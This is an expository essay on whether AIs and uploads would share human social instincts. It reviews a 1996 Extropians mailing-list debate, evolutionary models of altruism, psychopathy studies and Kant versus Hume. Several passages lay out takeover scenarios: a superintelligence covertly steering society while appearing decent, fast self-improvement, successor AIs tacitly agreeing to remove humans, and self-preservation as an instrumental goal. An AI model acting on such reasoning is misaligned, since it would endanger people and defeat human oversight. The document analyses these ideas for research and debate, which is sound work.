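# Human social instincts and the moral motives of artificial and transhuman minds

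## The question and the 1996 argument over it

A social instinct is an inborn drive or reaction concerning other people, such as sympathy, shame or the wish to retaliate. Humans inherit theirs from ancestors who lived in groups and depended on one another. A designed mind has no such ancestors, and people who expect such minds to arrive have argued since the 1990s over whether one would have anything like sympathy, whether it would kill without hesitation if it had none, and whether law could restrain an agent that does not fear death as people do. An early version of the argument took place on the Extropians mailing list in August and September 1996.

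### Kinds of mind and kinds of motive

An engineered mind is one whose motives somebody deliberately made or altered. The term covers artificial intelligences (AIs), enhanced humans and uploads. An upload is a working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer. "Transhuman agent" is a narrower term for a mind that began as a human, or as a copy of one, and has since been altered beyond the normal human range. An AI built from scratch is therefore an engineered mind but not a transhuman agent.

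The distinction matters because an upload begins with a full set of human instincts, though these may not last. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected fast and cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution a strong force on human values again, so that later generations of uploads might not want what the first volunteers wanted. An AI begins with whatever its makers put in, on purpose or by accident, which may not include anything like a human instinct.

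A moral motive is whatever moves an agent to do what it believes is right. Some moral motives are scruples, which count against an act itself, regardless of its results. A consequentialist motive is a desire for some future state of the world, and it gives the agent a reason to do anything that would bring that state about. Someone whose only desire is to see a hospital built has a reason to poison a rich uncle who left money for it in his will. A scruple against poisoning would count against this however good the hospital would be. Agents also have instrumental goals, which they pursue only as a means to other goals. Staying in operation is the usual example, since a machine cannot finish its work once it is switched off.

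An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests it cares about. A machine's circle could include other machines, toward which it felt good will, and exclude humans. Deterrence and corrigibility are ways of controlling an agent that do not depend on its caring about anyone. Deterrence prevents an act by making the agent expect to lose more than it would gain. A corrigible AI accepts instruction, correction and shutdown even where its values differ from those of the people in charge.

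Knowing that an act is wrong is different from having a motive to refrain from it. A swindler may know exactly what will happen to the couple whose savings he takes, and may agree that taking them is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can have this knowledge without any motive to act on it. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong thereby has at least some motive against it. If internalism is false, a machine could answer every question in ethics correctly and care about none of the answers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan with a list of statements, one of which was that internalism is false. He placed it under the heading of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence can serve any compact goal. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of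 jargon to say whether he agreed.

It is just as easy to confuse a motive that is human in origin with behaviour that merely looks human. If an upload is a good copy, it comforts a widow out of the same pity the original person would have felt. A program might produce the same words because its makers rewarded words of that kind, or because it is trying to get her money, and nobody could tell the motive from the messages alone. Behaviour that looks inhuman can also have a human motive. An upload that makes ten thousand copies of itself does something no human has done, perhaps from an ordinary human wish to go on living.

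### The exchange on the Extropians list

The Extropians were technological optimists who hoped to outgrow the human body. *The Extropian Creed* includes among their hopes and political principles the transfer of human personalities into faster and more durable hardware, the rule of law, decentralized power and a preference for bargaining over battle. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, their email list began in 1991, and it and its offshoots had thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another Extropian in person. Also in 1991, their magazine, *Extropy*, published an essay on "Privately Produced Law". Subscribers were used to thinking about how order could exist without a central authority and about minds outside human bodies.

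The dispute began when one subscriber, David Musick, remarked that present forms of life would not have much chance against the advanced forms technology would produce, and that he sort of thought this was a good thing. On 25 August, Peter Voss (1996) replied in *Controlling AI* that he would die trying. He wanted major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted everyone, so that its builders would understand human purposes well enough to give AI the same purposes. The next morning, Anders Sandberg (1996) doubted that assigned goals would last, since a flexible or evolving AI would probably change them. He preferred AI that grew as an extension of human minds, so that people would enter the posthuman world as an old but indispensable part of the system, like the brainstem.

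A parallel thread, "Thinking about the future", was about whether humans and their successors would compete at all. Sandberg thought they might occupy different niches. On 26 August Max More (1996), president of the Extropy Institute and editor of its magazine, replied in *Re: Thinking about the future* that both might still occupy the same niche for a time. He thought superintelligence would probably come before really good robots, in which case the new minds would live in the computer networks that people relied on for crucial functions. They would still need humans for physical work, but they could extort a great deal. He concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values and motivations they built in. In another post sent at almost the same time, More promised to encourage builders to choose values that made an AI less likely to destroy humans or disregard their interests,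 though he would much rather see machines that augmented human intelligence directly.

Hanson (1996) replied two hours later that More gave too much credit to values and too little to social institutions. He wrote that the United States is not usually at war with Mexico, and that this has little to do with how much Americans personally value Mexican lives. He also didn't think affection keeps tall people from slaughtering short ones. In his view, armed nations deter each other, laws deter crime within a nation, and people need one another in various ways. He saw little to fear from AIs as long as nobody enslaved them and they had a place in existing institutions, owning property and forming alliances with nations and corporations. He added that people did have to fear an AI that could do their job better and would do it for less.

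That evening Voss objected that social institutions are themselves caused by values and based on them. Other subscribers kept looking for ways to get the values right. Sandberg suspected that values might be hard to code and liked an idea from David Brin's science fiction, in which an AI acquires human values by being brought up somewhat like a child. The unsigned *controlling AI* (1996) proposed building the whole motivational structure around love of humans. An AI that cherished people would want its own creations to cherish them too, so the motive would be passed on. The writer did not expect to mind being a superintelligence's pet, given reasonable freedom.

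On 27 August, Nick Bostrom (1996), a philosopher writing from the London School of Economics, asked whether Hanson's claim rested on the idea that human values are roughly constant, or largely fixed by society, so that the social framework does most to determine how powerful agents behave. Hanson said no. He argued that deterrence by law and armed force is robust, keeping the peace in many different circumstances and among agents with very different values, so it hardly matters what an agent is like inside. Three days later Bostrom asked whether Hanson really meant that a somewhat malicious AI would refrain from harming humans because harming them was illegal and the police would come and get it. Hanson confirmed that he did. In the worst case, he said, people would hunt the AI down and kill it, and if that did not deter it enough, they might kill all its kin as well, which he called "an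 ancient idea."

In his reply of 3 September, Bostrom argued that a moderate AI, something like a very brilliant human, would cause limited trouble. Its keepers would switch it off if it misbehaved in the laboratory, and one in charge of a banking system could do great economic damage but would not cause total destruction. Transhumanists, however, usually had in mind a machine a million times faster than any human brain. Bostrom asked whether such a machine could steer a society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while always appearing to be a "perfectly decent machine". Its success would depend on how much sociology and psychology remained for it to discover, and on how close society already was to a disaster, such as a deadly virus from a medical experiment or an incident between China and the United States. If only one such AI existed and it was malicious, he thought it could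 probably annihilate humanity within decades.

Hanson granted that one mean super-AI far ahead of the rest of the world would have everyone at its mercy, as would one person with sole control of nanotechnology, nuclear weapons or "homemade black holes". But he thought the AI scenario was unrealistic, because any one AI would probably not be far ahead of the others, and they could police each other.

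Dan Clemmensen thought Bostrom's estimate was too mild. According to Clemmensen (1996), an AI can add to its own computing capacity, use the added intelligence to find further improvements, and so become able to destroy humanity in weeks. He also dropped the assumption of malice, arguing that an AI was likely to destroy humanity as a side effect unless actively preserving humanity was one of its goals. In an earlier post, on 30 August, he had imagined a superintelligence that converts all the mass in the solar system into computing units in order to think faster. It might have no wish to harm anyone and still not think humans worth considering.

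The most hopeful replies came from Eric Watt Forste, who wrote twice on the evening of 3 September. His first argument drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that market prices put it to use. Forste (1996) argued that a superintelligence would need an enormous network of sensors and limbs to do anything physical, and that five billion human beings already formed one. He added that these people held local knowledge that no one could extract efficiently except by trading with them, or possibly by uplifting them all.

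Later that evening, Forste turned to motives in a post headed *Thinking about the future*. He doubted that destroying civilization would remain a superintelligence's primary aim, though he accepted that one with that aim could succeed and that a superintelligence could manipulate society as Bostrom described. He argued that if a mind had many projects, most of them would go better with human cooperation, and they would soon outweigh a basic wish to destroy. He compared this wish to bloodlust in people, which is usually damped by the desires for sex, money and power by consent, because violence serves those desires badly in a modern society. He suspected that greater intelligence would strengthen this effect. He admitted that he might be ignoring a real danger and asked for solid counterarguments.

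On 4 September Bostrom gave several reasons why Hanson's mutual policing might fail. An AI clever enough to redesign itself could improve much faster than its rivals, and with access to a nanotechnology laboratory it might win before anyone else knew there was a contest. In a slower scenario there would be other AIs, but they would in effect be the first one's offspring and might inherit its values. They could then tacitly agree to get rid of humans. He also asked what would make the first AI bad. It might be a programming accident. A bad group might have built the AI for military or commercial purposes, in which case success would make the group more powerful and its values would probably go into later machines as well. Or there might be moral convergence, in which sufficiently intelligent beings come to value the same things, possibly because values are in some sense objective, and see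 that annihilating humans is for the best. He added in brackets that perhaps people should then let it happen. Policing would not work against bad makers or moral convergence, even in the slow scenario, because the AIs doing the policing would share the culprit's outlook.

Clemmensen replied to Forste the same day that humans would be useful to a superintelligence only for a short time. He wrote that it could order parts from machine-tool makers, hire people to assemble the first nanotechnology, and within weeks have more sensors and effectors than all of humanity. He answered the argument from many projects with a single example. Many different goals are best served by increasing computing capacity as much as possible, he argued, and a mind with any of them might convert all available resources, including people. He could find no utilitarian argument for such a mind to spare humanity, but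 he hoped that its greater intelligence and knowledge would lead it to discover a compelling reason to be nice. His hope and Bostrom's fear of moral convergence both depend on the premise that a mind that saw a moral truth would act on it.

### The three claims

Three claims come out of this exchange, though nobody on the list set them out together.

One claim is that engineered minds need not have human social instincts, which is weaker than saying that they will lack them. *controlling AI* called what humans love "basically arbitrary", a legacy of evolution that happens to favour survival, and suggested that designers could install something similar. On 4 September Nadia Reed Raven St Crow (1996) asked why anyone would assume that machines would by default take on the malicious and capricious traits of a primate merely because primates had built them. Sandberg's proposal to give machines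 an upbringing assumes that they would respond to it as a child does. A later post to the list, *Re: Posthuman Politics*, denied that they would have to, arguing that humans use childhood and adolescence to develop social graces that are already innate, and that an AI might acquire them some other way.

Another claim is that minds without these instincts might kill without scruple. Clemmensen's converted solar system is one version. Musick gave a plainer one in November, by which time he saw a serious problem where he had earlier seen survival of the fittest. In *Transforming Ourselves*, Musick (1996) wrote that far more advanced minds would see humans as wasteful arrangements of matter and energy, and would think no more of destroying them than people think of killing bacteria when they wash their hands. Such minds could kill people without hating them, because they would have no reason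 to object to the killing itself. Forste's argument doesn't provide that reason either, since it gives them grounds to spare people only while cooperation is useful to them.

The remaining claim is that law works through a fear of death, which engineered minds may lack. Hanson meant his deterrence to work across a wide variety of values, but his worst case ended in killing the offender, and the threat of death deters only an agent that wants to avoid dying. St Crow asked whether an AI able to back itself up endlessly would see death as a threat. She meant this as reassurance, since a machine that nobody could really endanger would have little reason to attack anyone. But her question also casts doubt on Hanson's deterrent. Destroying one copy may matter little to such an agent while others remain, and destroying its kin deters it only if it cares what happens to them.

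## How human social instincts restrain violence and how they cause it

### Why such instincts could evolve

Natural selection favours whatever leads an animal to leave more copies of its genes, so an instinct to help others at one's own expense needs explaining. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave an explanation in 1964. Relatives inherit many of the same genes, and a gene that makes an animal help its relatives will often be helping copies of itself. Hamilton's rule states when this pays:

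rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper can expect to lose by helping, and B is the number the recipient can expect to gain. The relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that two individuals have inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and about 0 for strangers.

Suppose that helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. If the recipient is a sibling, relatedness times benefit (rB) is 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, so selection favours helping. For a cousin, rB is only 0.375, and the benefit would have to exceed 8 offspring for selection to favour helping. No benefit is large enough for a stranger, because r is 0.

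The rule also covers harm. It favours an attack when g > rh, where g is the number of offspring the attacker gains and h is the number the victim loses. Suppose a man would gain 1 and his victim would lose 3. The rule doesn't favour the attack if the victim is his sister, since half of 3 is 1.5, but it does if she is his cousin. If she is a stranger, it favours the attack for any gain. Kinship can therefore explain restraint within a family, but people also refrain from attacking unrelated neighbours.

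Repeated dealings can explain some of that. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

The calculation changes if the players expect to meet again. Let d be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low when another meeting is unlikely or the player cares little about the future. Suppose that the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d) in all. Cooperation is at least as good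 when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At d = 0.2, when the players will probably not meet again, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

All this assumes that the partner can retaliate. If the partner has to keep cooperating, the cheat gets 5 in every round instead of 3, and so does better by cheating however much they value the future. Weak retaliation isn't enough either. If the partner can only reduce the cheat's payoff from 5 to 3, then P = 3 and the threshold rises to 1, which d never reaches as long as the game might end. Hanson's argument for deterrence, made on the Extropians list, has the same structure and, as he conceded, the same limit.

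Selection seems to have given people feelings that usually led to advantageous behaviour without their having to calculate either formula. A woman who dives into a river to save her brother hasn't estimated how closely they are related, and she would probably dive in after an adopted brother too. The neuroscientist Jean Decety (2021) argues that animals pass emotions to one another automatically, and that this helps them coordinate, form bonds and defend themselves against predators. Anger can similarly make people retaliate without calculation. A man with a temper may hit back even when the fight will harm him more than the original injury did, and people who know this are careful around him.

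A feeling that evolved because it benefited the people who had it need not be selfish. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) defends the hypothesis that sympathy for someone in need gives a person the ultimate goal of making the other better off. He contrasts it with La Rochefoucauld's view that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. If Batson is right, sympathy gives people a reason to help even when the help will never be returned, which the repeated game cannot do.

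### A proposed mechanism: four social rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has hypothesized a mechanism that could produce such feelings, but nobody has found the circuit he describes. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into areas that learn during a person's life, mainly the cortex, and areas wired by genes, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate areas send reward signals, for example when a hungry person eats, and the person comes to want whatever reliably precedes a reward.

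Social rewards are harder to explain than the reward for food. Genes can build a crude detector for faces or voices, but they can't specify in advance which neurons in a man's cortex will represent the fact that Rita thinks he is stupid. Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* proposes an answer, using the example of watching somebody get punched in the stomach. The thought of another person's stomach overlaps with the thought of one's own, so the sight sets off a faint, very brief version of one's own reaction to a punch. The innate areas of the brain can use this signal as information about what the other person feels, and respond with a reward or a punishment.

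The model in *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) has four kinds of reward. Which one the brain produces depends on whether it treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about oneself at the time.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness pleases me and their suffering distresses me | Approval: I want them to like and admire me, and to give me credit rather than blame |
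| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering pleases me and their happiness annoys me | Provocation: I want to pick a fight with them |

Sympathy restrains violence because hurting a friend is unpleasant for the person who does it. The desire for approval may restrain more, since it applies to anything that friends and admired people would think badly of. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that people can get the reward of approval, which they feel as pride, just by imagining how they look to someone they admire. He guesses that they may do so 10,000 times a day. This also discourages, at least slightly, misdeeds that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out does not immediately remove the fear.

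*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* separately gives approval a large role, arguing that approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment from early in human history and so helped to pass norms on. But approval can support almost any norm. Byrnes's list of what people do to fit in includes being both honest and ruthless. A boy whose heroes are ruthless will be proud of having no pity.

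Byrnes is fairly confident of the general picture of the brain but much less confident of the four rewards, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. When a reader asked about the friend-or-enemy setting, he said that as far as he knew, science had not yet identified the groups of neurons it would need. Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 1*, objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing him. Byrnes's answer to a similar case was that the same person may seem a friend or an enemy depending on what one notices about him, and that the setting can switch back and forth quickly. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can always suppose that a switch took place.

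Beren Millidge proposed a rival account of empathy in 2023, arguing that it is a natural consequence of how brains learn what is good and bad for them and did not have to evolve for its social benefits. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes objects that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone has different opinions of tofu and feta. His theory of learning also implies that a brain that at first treated another person's toothache like its own would soon learn the difference, because the other person's toothache doesn't hurt it, unless something innate kept the reaction going. On Millidge's account, an artificial mind that learns in the same way might acquire some empathy without anybody intending it. Byrnes's account implies that somebody has to put it there, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he considers doing so with sympathy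 and approval while leaving out the two hostile rewards.

### The aversion to doing harm

A person who recoils from stabbing a boy may be reacting to what would happen to the boy, which is a consequentialist motive, or to the act of stabbing, which is a scruple. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) point out that psychologists had done little to find out which.

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tried to separate the two by having people perform violent acts they knew were harmless. They assigned 108 adults to three conditions. In the first, participants carried out five pretend attacks: they hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he had a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a disabled metal handgun at his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. In the second, participants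 watched someone else do these things. In the third, they made similar movements for nonviolent purposes, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife or knocking dust out of a hand broom.

Participants who acted held the hammer, gun or other object for a minute first, and those who watched waited for a minute. Everyone then sat quietly for a minute afterwards. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, the resistance that blood meets as it flows through the body. It rises when small blood vessels tighten, as they do in people under threat.

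Before the act, resistance had risen by an average of 75 units in people about to attack, 34 in those about to watch and 29 in those about to do a harmless task. Afterwards it was 47 units above the resting level in the attackers, 10 above it in the watchers and 28 below it in the third group. The difference was already present before the first action, when nobody had yet done or seen anything, with average rises of about 90, 31 and 30.

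Carrying out the pretend attacks disturbed people more than watching them did. If the attacks were disturbing only because they made people imagine an injured man, watching should have been just as disturbing. The researchers conclude that people are averse to the action itself. They still think empathy matters, and they favour the psychologist James Blair's explanation of how the aversion is learned. In his account, a child who hits another child sees him cry, which is unpleasant, and after enough repetitions hitting itself becomes unpleasant.

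This evidence is decent but limited. Equipment failures and other problems removed 33 people from the physiological analysis, and the attackers' responses varied so much that the standard deviation was about as large as the average. Attackers and watchers also reported feeling equally bad afterwards. Being asked to smash a baby doll in front of a stranger could also be stressful for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as embarrassment or wondering what the experimenter would think, and cutting a cardboard loaf doesn't control for those reasons.

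In a separate study of 108 people, Cushman and colleagues also tested whether resistance was linked to moral judgment. They measured it while participants counted backwards in sevens, then asked how acceptable it would be to push one person out of a sinking lifeboat to save the rest. People whose resistance rose more found pushing less acceptable (r = −0.31). However, only 51 people gave usable data, and the link disappeared when the answer was a simple yes or no. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, later argued that aversion to performing an action strongly influences how people judge others who perform it.

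If the aversion is a response to how an action looks and feels, it will not protect every potential victim. *Simulating Murder* gives the examples of signing an order for torture and pressing the button that releases a bomb. Neither movement resembles an attack, and no one grows up seeing either one make another child cry. People who do these things know the consequences and may feel sympathy or shame, but they feel less of the bodily resistance that would make it hard to cut a man's throat.

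### Psychopathy

The behaviour of people who have these reactions only weakly is a rough test of what the reactions do. Psychopathy is a personality disturbance whose signs include callousness, deceit, shallow emotion and a lack of remorse. Clinicians usually measure it with the 20-item revised Psychopathy Checklist. Robert Hare, who created the checklist, diagnoses psychopathy at a total score of 30 or more, according to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* puts the condition at about 1% of the general population. The share is higher in prison. *Psychopathy to Altruism* gives estimates of 16% of male prisoners in the United States, and about 8% of male and 2% of female prisoners in England and Wales.

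Psychopathic offenders are also more than twice as likely as others to reoffend. A systematic review, *The Link between Individual Personality Traits and Criminality*, lists psychopathy as a risk factor for instrumental violence, which is violence used to get something else, such as money. This is what one would expect if sympathy and shame ordinarily keep people from using force for gain.

Part of the link between psychopathy and crime comes from how psychopathy is diagnosed, though, because the checklist gives points for antisocial behaviour and a criminal history. The American figure also means that 84% of male prisoners are not psychopaths. *Psychopathy to Altruism* describes successful psychopaths ranging from con artists to leading statesmen, so weak social feeling does not always lead to prison, or even to violence.

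Byrnes offers a speculative explanation of psychopathy. In his model, the strength of every social reward depends on physiological arousal, such as the jolt of meeting another person's eye. He suggests that people of the best-known psychopathic type have unusually low arousal, so all four social rewards would be weak in them, while hunger and other drives that don't depend on arousal would stay at full strength. He uses this to explain why they so readily make others pity them, since pity is useful and they wouldn't feel the embarrassment that stops most people from seeking it.

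Researchers disagree about what psychopaths know about right and wrong. In the 1990s, Blair found that they had trouble telling moral rules from conventional ones. Most adults think hitting a waiter is wrong in a way that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is not, but the psychopaths tended to treat the two as equally forbidden. One interpretation was that people without normal emotions never properly learn what morality is.

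Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, argued against this reading. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders, all from a forensic psychiatric hospital in the Netherlands, with 35 men with no convictions. During a standard stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in both other groups but not in the psychopaths. Each man then answered 21 dilemmas. In 7, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other 14, it was personal, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

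All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and they did not differ significantly on either. The men also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

The study supports less than its title claims. With only 14 psychopaths, it could easily have missed a real difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where harming someone would benefit other people, the psychopaths were on average the most willing to do it, and in 4 of those the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. The researchers also set the threshold for psychopathy at 26, and the group's average score, about 27, was below the usual cut-off. The dilemmas didn't measure whether the men cared, so the researchers inferred that they didn't from their crimes and flat stress responses.

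Later evidence is mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes it as well replicated that people with more psychopathic traits prefer to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Most of the studies it discusses in detail used online workers and students rather than prisoners. Their most consistent finding is that such people give less weight to moral norms. In several samples they also gave less weight to consequences, which suggests that they aren't simply more devoted to good results. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) report that high psychopathic traits alter moral choice but not moral judgment. That fits the idea of knowing without caring, but it is hard to reconcile with the Dutch study, which asked the men whether they would make the sacrifice and found no difference.

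Researchers also still disagree about whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. A later experiment by Aharoni and colleagues found that psychopathy as a whole did not predict poor performance, but they had told participants that exactly half of the items belonged in each category. *Psychopaths and blame* argues that this let clever participants do well, and notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. Participants who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist still did worse. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* calls the evidence on psychopaths' moral judgments quite mixed, but adds that they very often do as well as other people at sorting words like "theft" and "charity" into wrong and right.

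On balance, people with weak social feelings can usually say which acts others consider wrong, but this knowledge seems to matter much less to them than to most people. Psychopaths are only a limited guide to how an engineered mind would behave, because they are often impulsive, plan badly and fail to learn from punishment, and some of their violence may come from these traits rather than from a lack of sympathy. A machine without sympathy might have perfect self-control, which could make it less violent than a psychopath or more effective at violence.

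### Violence that the instincts produce

Most violent people are not psychopaths, and the instincts that restrain people from violence also give them reasons for it. Retaliation makes cooperation possible in the repeated game, but it can also destroy cooperation. Suppose two farmers each cooperate until the other cheats and then never cooperate again. If a cow strays and its owner believes his neighbour stole it, each gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, and each thinks the other started it. Anger also persists when there is nothing left to deter. A father who kills his daughter's murderer will not get her back, and he may spend the rest of his life in prison.

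In Byrnes's model, revenge begins when the brain moves someone from friend to enemy, after which that person's pain is welcome. The model also suggests why people punish offenders who have not harmed them. A reader objected that approval could sustain a custom of punishment but could not start one. Byrnes replied that people naturally get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and that everyone learns to read anger as a sign of what a person values. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris prizes honesty, Carol can show that she prizes it too by turning on Ella for lying. A man might join a lynch mob for a similar reason when his friends are watching.

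Hatred of outsiders needs more explaining than indifference to them. When relatedness (r) is zero, Hamilton's rule gives no reason to spare a stranger, but it also gives no reason to sacrifice anything to hurt him. The usual explanation is that groups fought each other. Nautilus' *No, You Can't Feel Sorry for Everyone* claims that love of one's own group and hatred of others have the same basis in the brain and evolved together, because loyalty helped our ancestors fight off threatening groups. It also claims that empathy is a zero-sum game and that compassion for everyone on Earth is psychologically impossible. These last two claims do not follow from the first. Even if loyalty evolved in wartime, people who have no enemies may still feel it, and a person can refuse to harm anyone on Earth without being able to grieve for eight billion people individually.

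*Social drives 1* also lists several ways sympathy can fail without hatred. People may not think about the victim at all, may think him unimportant, or may persuade themselves that he is doing fine. They may also dehumanize him, which in Byrnes's terms means that the innate detectors never register a person. This may happen when someone stares at a beggar's deformity instead of his face, or thinks of a slave as a sort of automaton.

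Sympathy gives people a motive to deny or ignore others' suffering. Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and people can end that feeling either by helping or by no longer seeing the person as someone who suffers. A slave owner with some sympathy for others therefore has a stronger motive to believe that slaves feel little than one with none. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend, and he suggests that part of the answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

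The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue more broadly in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, by which they mean that the attacker feels he ought to do it. In their view, he is trying to create, protect or restore a relationship as he thinks it should be. Examples include a father who beats his son for disobedience, a family that kills a daughter it believes has disgraced it, and a gang member who shoots a man for insulting his friend. Fiske and Rai use "moral" to describe the attacker's motive, not to defend the act.

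The thesis explains revenge and punishment better than dehumanization does. An avenger usually wants his victim to suffer and to know why, which would make no sense if he saw the victim as an automaton. The thesis also explains why some killers are proud of what they did and expect their neighbours to approve.

The claim that most violence is morally motivated is harder to accept. Nobody has counted the world's violent acts by motive, and a collection of feuds, duels and honour killings can show that moral violence is common without showing that it outnumbers robbery and bullying. Attackers' own accounts are weak evidence, because a man who hit his wife in a drunken rage has a motive to say afterwards that she deserved it. The definition is also broad. If wanting respect from a victim is enough to make an attack moral, the thesis covers a mugger who loses his temper when his victim laughs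 at him, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The instrumental violence associated with psychopathy is a better candidate for an exception, since a man who kills for an inheritance need not think that anyone deserved to die.

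## Whether reasoning alone would give a mind moral motives

A man who kills for an inheritance usually knows that killing is wrong. If this knowledge were enough to stop any agent that thought clearly about it, an engineered mind would not need sympathy or shame, and its makers could make it good just by making it intelligent. Immanuel Kant believed that reason can move an agent to do what is right without help from any desire, while David Hume believed that reason alone cannot move anyone to act.

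### Kant and Hume

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. If the rule against lying rested on pity for people who believe lies, it would not bind someone who felt no pity. Kant thought it obvious that the rule binds such a person too, so he concluded that it must come from reason, which all rational beings share.

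Kant proposed a test that makes no use of feelings. An agent should act only on a principle that it could will everyone to follow. One of his examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man's own promise would get him nothing. His plan relies on a practice that his principle would destroy, and he can see this without caring about the lender.

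Kant thought that a person who lacked sympathy could still be moral. He imagined a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them because it is his duty. This man, Kant thought, could have a higher worth than someone who helps out of good nature. Kant also held that a perfectly good being would not experience the moral law as a command, since it would never want to do anything else.

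It is harder to see how a principle could move anyone. Kant's best evidence that one can is a story in *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A prince threatens to kill a man immediately unless he gives false testimony against someone honourable. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant was sure the man would admit that he could. The love of life is about the strongest desire anyone has, so the man must be able to act on something other than desire.

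Hume had argued the opposite in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that reasoning discovers either relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or causes and effects. A merchant adds up his debts because he wants to pay them, and if he didn't care about paying, the total would not move him to act. Reason can't condemn what he wants either, because a desire doesn't describe the world and so can't be false. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

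Hume then applied this to morality, arguing that moral opinions cannot come from reason alone because they affect what people do and reason alone does not. He suggested that people overlook this because some passions, such as steady kindness to one's children, are calm and so are easy to mistake for reason. He could have explained the prince's victim in the same way. The man may pity the accused, or he may be unable to bear what his friends would think, which on Byrnes's account could restrain him even if they never found out.

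The main reply to Hume is that reason requires more of people than he allowed. Christine Korsgaard made this reply in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), pointing out that people can know what they want and how to get it and still fail to act. A man with toothache may want relief, know that a dentist would provide it, and stay at home. He is irrational even though all his beliefs are true, so reason must require something of him besides true beliefs. If Hume's followers accept this, they need a further argument to show that reason cannot also set requirements for his ends.

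This reopens the question without settling it in Kant's favour. The man with toothache already wants relief, and reason only leads him to see a dentist. A chess program similarly works out a good move from the aim of checkmate, and improving its search doesn't make it care about a losing opponent's distress.

Kant later allowed that a being might reason very well and have no moral motive. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he wrote that the most rational being in the world might still need incentives from its inclinations in order to act. It might work out expertly how to satisfy those inclinations without suspecting that there was a moral law. He thought such a being would lack the capacity that makes people responsible for what they do. So even if Kant is right about people, an engineer who builds an excellent artificial planner cannot assume that it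 has this capacity.

### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin quoted Kant's question about where duty comes from and tried to answer it from natural history. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. In his view, social instincts are always present, while hunger and fear are strong for a time and then fade. His example is a swallow that deserts her young to migrate. If she had a human memory, he thought, she would be in agony when she arrived in the south, picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger.

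He did not think every such conscience would resemble ours. If people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering. A queen bee kills daughters who might replace her, and workers drive out or kill the drones, their brothers, when the mating season is over. By then a drone has almost no chance of leaving offspring and is still eating the honey, so Hamilton's rule hardly counts against killing him.

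The passage shows that a mind can have a conscience unlike a human one. A bee-woman who spared her brother would feel guilty, and the other women would think her weak or selfish. Her scruples would be real, but acting on them would mean killing him. A mind that is sincere, dutiful and incapable of hypocrisy could therefore be very dangerous to anyone its duties did not protect.

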